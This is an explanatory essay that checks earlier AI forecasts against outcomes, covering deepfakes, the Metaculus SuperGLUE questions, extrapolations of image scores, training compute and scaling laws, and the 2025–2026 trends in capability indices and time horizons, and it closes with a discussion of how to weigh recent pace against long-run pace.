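*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable from genuine recordings. They described fake videos of politicians and automatically written fake news, and thought synthetic material might come to make up a large part of the media. They also expected people would find it easier to dismiss real evidence as forged. They called their scenarios plausible uses rather than definitive forecasts and attached no probabilities, so no one can calculate a Brier score for them.

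The technical forecasts largely came true, though a little late. The best measurements of voice copying date from 2025, two years after the five-year forecast window closed. On 22 May 2023, three months after the window closed, an AI-generated photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and briefly moved the US stock market. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* describes the lasting harm as nominal.

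Some commentators were confident that a deepfake, a realistic fake made with machine learning, would disrupt the 2020 US election, but none did. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* reports an analysis of a database of political deepfakes, with special attention to the 2024 US election. Most were not meant to mislead anyone; many were satire, and others promoted a candidate.

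*Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020), a forecast from May 2020, dealt mainly with adoption, as did Hwang's longer report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Disinformation campaigns had made little use of deepfakes by then. A state-of-the-art fake required up to eight processors costing several thousand dollars each, technical skill, and plenty of footage of the target. A slowed-down video or an old photograph with a false caption was cheaper and often worked as well.

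In his CSET report, Hwang expected easy-to-use apps to remove the need for skill, and they did. He also expected detection to limit the damage, because a popular app fills the web with output that researchers can use to train detectors. He therefore concluded that common fakes could be "kept largely at bay", and that the greater threat would come from a few custom-made fakes by well-funded groups, using models whose output detectors had not been trained on.

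This part of the forecast looks too optimistic. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2025), Hany Farid wrote that deepfakes had become much more realistic and accessible between January 2024 and October 2025, and that criminals had greatly increased their use of them. Much of this criminal use is fraud against individuals and companies. A detector run by a social network can't check a phone call, which may be one reason detection has helped less than Hwang expected.

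Two of the limits Hwang relied on also weakened. He thought a convincing fake would still require a large amount of data on the person depicted, but by 2025 a voice-cloning service needed only about four minutes of recordings. He also thought many fakes would need human scriptwriters for the foreseeable future, but in the same month as his forecast, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. Hwang did warn that conversational programs posing as people might matter more than fake video.

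Vaguer forecasts were easier to get right. Biometric Update's *Harmful application of deepfakes growing rapidly online, new report warns* quotes Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, who expected deepfakes to become "better, cheaper, and easier to make" within a relatively short time, based on the rate of AI progress. All three happened, but the forecast gave no date or amount, so it can't be used to check whether anyone had judged the rate correctly.

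### The SuperGLUE question

The language benchmark SuperGLUE came out in May 2019 with a human baseline of 89.8. That August, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asked whether a single language model would reach an average score of 90% by May 2020 (*By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score*, Metaculus, 2019).

Google's T5 model scored 88.9 within five months of the benchmark's launch. When the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* went to press, the median forecast was a 90% chance that a model would reach 90% by the deadline. The Metaculus page shows a community prediction of 85%. No model reached 90% in time, and the question resolved as "No".

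The forecasters had seen T5 come within 1.1 points of the target with about half a year to go. But the target was above human level, where the remaining questions are hard or have disputed answers. Progress slowed so much that models didn't close the 0.9-point gap between T5 and the human baseline until 30 December 2020. An 85% forecast should fail about one time in seven, so this miss doesn't prove the crowd was overconfident in general.

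The same community then made the opposite mistake. Barnett (2020) asked for the date in *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*, and the median answer was 11 March 2021, ten weeks too late. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14?* (2020), the forecast was 90.5 and the result was 90.4. This forecast was easier to get right because the question stayed open until February 2021, when models had already passed the human baseline and the score had little room to move.

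Results on a larger set of questions were also mixed. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined a Metaculus tournament on AI progress in which 69 of 111 questions had clear answers. On a scale where guessing scores zero, the forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions on the site that asked for a number or date. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat guessing. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, the forum version of the study, adds that forecasts that were too high tended to miss badly. The true value was more often below the range that forecasters considered at least 10% likely than just under their median.

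### Extending the image scores of 2018

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the data available at an earlier date and compares the forecast with what happened next. In December 2018, a forecaster could have extrapolated from the image records, the growth of training compute, or the relationship between data and error.

The targets for the image forecasts are two results from diffusion models, which replaced GANs as image generators. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel reported an FID of 3.17 and an Inception Score of 9.46 on CIFAR-10 without using labels. In May 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol reached an FID of 2.97 on ImageNet at 128×128. The CIFAR-10 forecasts below extrapolate from the record for models without labels, which runs from DCGAN in November 2015 to SN-GAN in February 2018. The ImageNet forecasts extrapolate from the record between February and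 September 2018, using BigGAN's score without truncation.

| Score | Extended by the same points | Extended by the same percentage | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 FID, June 2020 | 5.1 | 12.2 | 3.17 |
| CIFAR-10 Inception Score, June 2020 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.46 |
| ImageNet FID, May 2021 | −78 | 0.04 | 2.97 |

On CIFAR-10, the FID improved more than either forecast predicted and the Inception Score improved less, for the same model. Part of the FID improvement comes from a difference in how it was measured. Miyato and colleagues had listed an FID of 7.8 for real photographs, so generated images could hardly score 3.17 by the same procedure. A forecaster who took 7.8 as the limit would have ruled out the actual result.

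The ImageNet forecasts fail because they assume that seven months of exceptionally fast progress would continue for almost three years. Extrapolating the change in points gives a negative distance, which is impossible, and extrapolating the percentage change predicts near-perfect images. Dhariwal and Nichol's score also benefited from guidance, a sampling method that, like truncation, trades variety for clearer images.

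The change in the leading method could not be predicted from the records. Diffusion models were introduced in 2015, but their prediction scores on CIFAR-10 were well behind PixelRNN's. Even the 2020 model needed up to 3.75 bits per dimension (lower is better), compared with PixelRNN's 3.00 four years earlier. A series of records includes only the leading methods, so it omits a weak method that is about to improve.

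The scores also did not measure the most useful change, which was that people could ask for a new image by describing it. In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, which drew pictures from written descriptions, and in 2022 DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion made such systems available to the public. BigGAN could draw a thousand kinds of object and StyleGAN's best-known version drew faces, but neither could draw a particular scene on request. The earlier scores tracked realism within a fixed set of images, so a generator's FID could fall to zero without it gaining that ability.

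### Extending the growth of training compute

In December 2018, the best-known estimate was OpenAI's, that compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. GPT-3, from May 2020, took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. The next table starts from two 2017 systems and also shows the slower rate that Sevilla and colleagues later estimated from a longer period.

| Starting point | Forecast growth, doubling every 3.4 months | Forecast growth, doubling every 5.7 months | Actual growth up to GPT-3 |
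|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 560-fold | 43-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Large Transformer, June 2017 | 1,260-fold | 71-fold | 13,500-fold |

Projecting the same rate forward gives a figure about 370 times too high from one starting point and 11 times too low from the other. Cost explains much of the difference. AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million by one estimate. If the price of computing had halved every two years, a run 560 times as large in May 2020 would have cost about $8 billion, far more than any developer was spending on a single model. The first Transformers were so cheap to train that companies could increase training compute more than ten-thousandfold before cost became a serious obstacle.

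A forecaster could have foreseen the spending limit by converting the trend into dollars, but would have had more trouble foreseeing that companies would move their largest budgets from games to language. Forecasters also couldn't tell from the compute trend what the extra operations would achieve, so someone who predicted GPT-3's compute exactly would still not have known that it could write an essay.

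### Extending the power laws of 2017

Researchers at Baidu had already measured what larger training runs achieve. For Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they trained models on larger and larger parts of the same dataset, roughly doubling the amount each time, and searched for the best model size at each step. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time. Over a wide range, the error followed a power law:

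$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{\beta}$$

Here $m$ is the amount of training data, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls.

| Task | Exponent $\beta$ | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | −0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting characters | −0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
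| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% |

With too little data, models did no better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues also expected every curve to flatten eventually at an error no model could avoid, though the real tasks they tested had not reached that point.

The power law was the best of the three methods for language, because it gave a reason to expect steady gains from scale. GPT was trained on roughly a billion words in 2018, and GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Under the power law, 300 times as much text lowers the prediction error by about 31%. That figure can't be checked exactly without a shared test, but the direction was right. The law also explained why the gain would require so much text, since halving the error takes about 36,000 times as much.

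The forecast of model size was much less accurate. Hestness and colleagues found that the best size grew as $m^{0.69}$, so 300 times the text calls for a model about 50 times as large. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was about 1,500 times as large as GPT. Later research concluded that developers had made models of that generation too large for their data, which is consistent with the rule's call for a smaller model.

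In 2017, Hestness and colleagues also reported that better designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. For language, however, they had compared only recurrent networks, and the Transformer's curve later proved steeper than the LSTM's. By Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable part of the error by 58% for a Transformer and 46% for an LSTM. A forecaster who trusted the 2017 result would have underestimated how much Transformers gain from scaling up.

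Prediction error doesn't measure everything GPT-3 learned to do. Given a few worked examples in its input, GPT-3 could attempt a new task with no further training. It scored 44% on a test of school and professional subjects introduced in September 2020, when most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists the unclear relationship between measurable error and general ability as a gap in forecasting methods. The power laws also couldn't be used to forecast progress in diffusion or text-to-image systems, because Hestness and colleagues tested programs that label images rather than generate them.

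Brundage and colleagues had thought that the first tasks AI mastered would probably be ones that had abundant examples and quick signals of progress, and that did not require common sense or a broad model of the world. This prediction fits faces and speech well. It fits GPT-3 less well because open-ended writing draws on common sense and knowledge of the world, and language models acquired much of both by predicting text.

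### How well trends have held since 2025

Current forecasts use better data, and 2026 was a hard test of them. The table projects two measures forward 15 months from GPT-5, released in August 2025, using an older and a more recent rate for each. Epoch AI's index rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after. METR's time horizon doubled every seven months over the long run and every four months in 2024.

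| Measure | GPT-5 | Forecast at older rate | Forecast at recent rate | Best public result, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | 160 | 169 | 174 |
| Time horizon | 2.3 hours | 10 hours | 31 hours | Up to 27 hours |

The recent rate was much closer on both measures, though even this rate was too low for the index, by about four months of progress. The horizon comparison is less exact because METR measured the 27-hour horizon on a new and harder set of tasks.

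A forecast of a slowdown did worse. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) modelled the time horizon as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. It predicted that growth from reasoning would be fastest in June 2026. Its forecast matched METR's exponential trend until about 3 July, then levelled off. By November, METR had instead found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

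The difficulty is that an S-curve looks exponential in its early part. If $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ the growth rate and $t_0$ the date of fastest growth, then well before $t_0$

$$\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}} \;\approx\; L e^{-kt_0}\, e^{kt}$$

Early data determine the product $Le^{-kt_0}$ but not the ceiling $L$ itself, so a high ceiling reached late fits about as well as a low ceiling reached soon. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* came out four months before the second turning point in its forecast, so the data could only weakly constrain the ceiling. The paper acknowledges that another breakthrough as large as reasoning would change the forecast.

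These successful extrapolations are not independent, because the index and the time horizon measure many of the same models and both lean towards work with checkable answers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the evidence. It found that few records connect a system's compute to its capability, that new versions of a benchmark do not always keep the old scale, and that many observations come from a few sources. Ten accurate forecasts of closely related series may therefore provide little more evidence for extrapolation than one.

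### Recent pace or long-run pace

Much depends on how far a forecaster lets recent results override the older trend. Suppose that the true current pace differs from the long-run pace by $d$, and that the measured recent pace is right on average but has an error variance of $v$. If the long-run pace is known precisely, the weight on the recent pace that minimises the expected squared error is

$$w = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + v}$$

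If the true difference $d$ is 7 index points a year and the standard error is 3, the recent pace should get a weight of $49/(49+9) = 0.84$. If the standard error is 7, the weight falls to one half. In practice $d$ is unknown, and the measured difference tends to be larger than $d$ because random error also adds to the gap between the two measured rates.

The case for a high weight is that the causes of progress have changed. Reasoning models introduced a new way to improve results, and METR's data from Anthropic suggest that AI is now speeding up research. Data on models from before 2024 contain no information about either effect. Epoch AI's tests of fitted curves also mostly favoured acceleration.

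A few systems that used very large amounts of compute exaggerated the pace of compute growth from 2012 to 2017, which is a reason for caution about the current acceleration in capability. Some of that acceleration may be a one-time jump that came with reasoning models, which would raise the measured pace but not the pace afterwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that extrapolating capability scores ignores what drives them. Slower growth in compute could slow progress, while AI's contribution to research could speed it up.

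The forecasting period also matters, because an error of 5 points a year in the assumed pace shifts a six-month forecast of the index by only 2.5 points but a four-year forecast by 20. For the next few months, the record since 2025 supports giving most weight to the recent pace. Over several years, fitting a line isn't enough, because a forecaster also has to judge whether spending, research methods and the tests themselves can sustain that pace.
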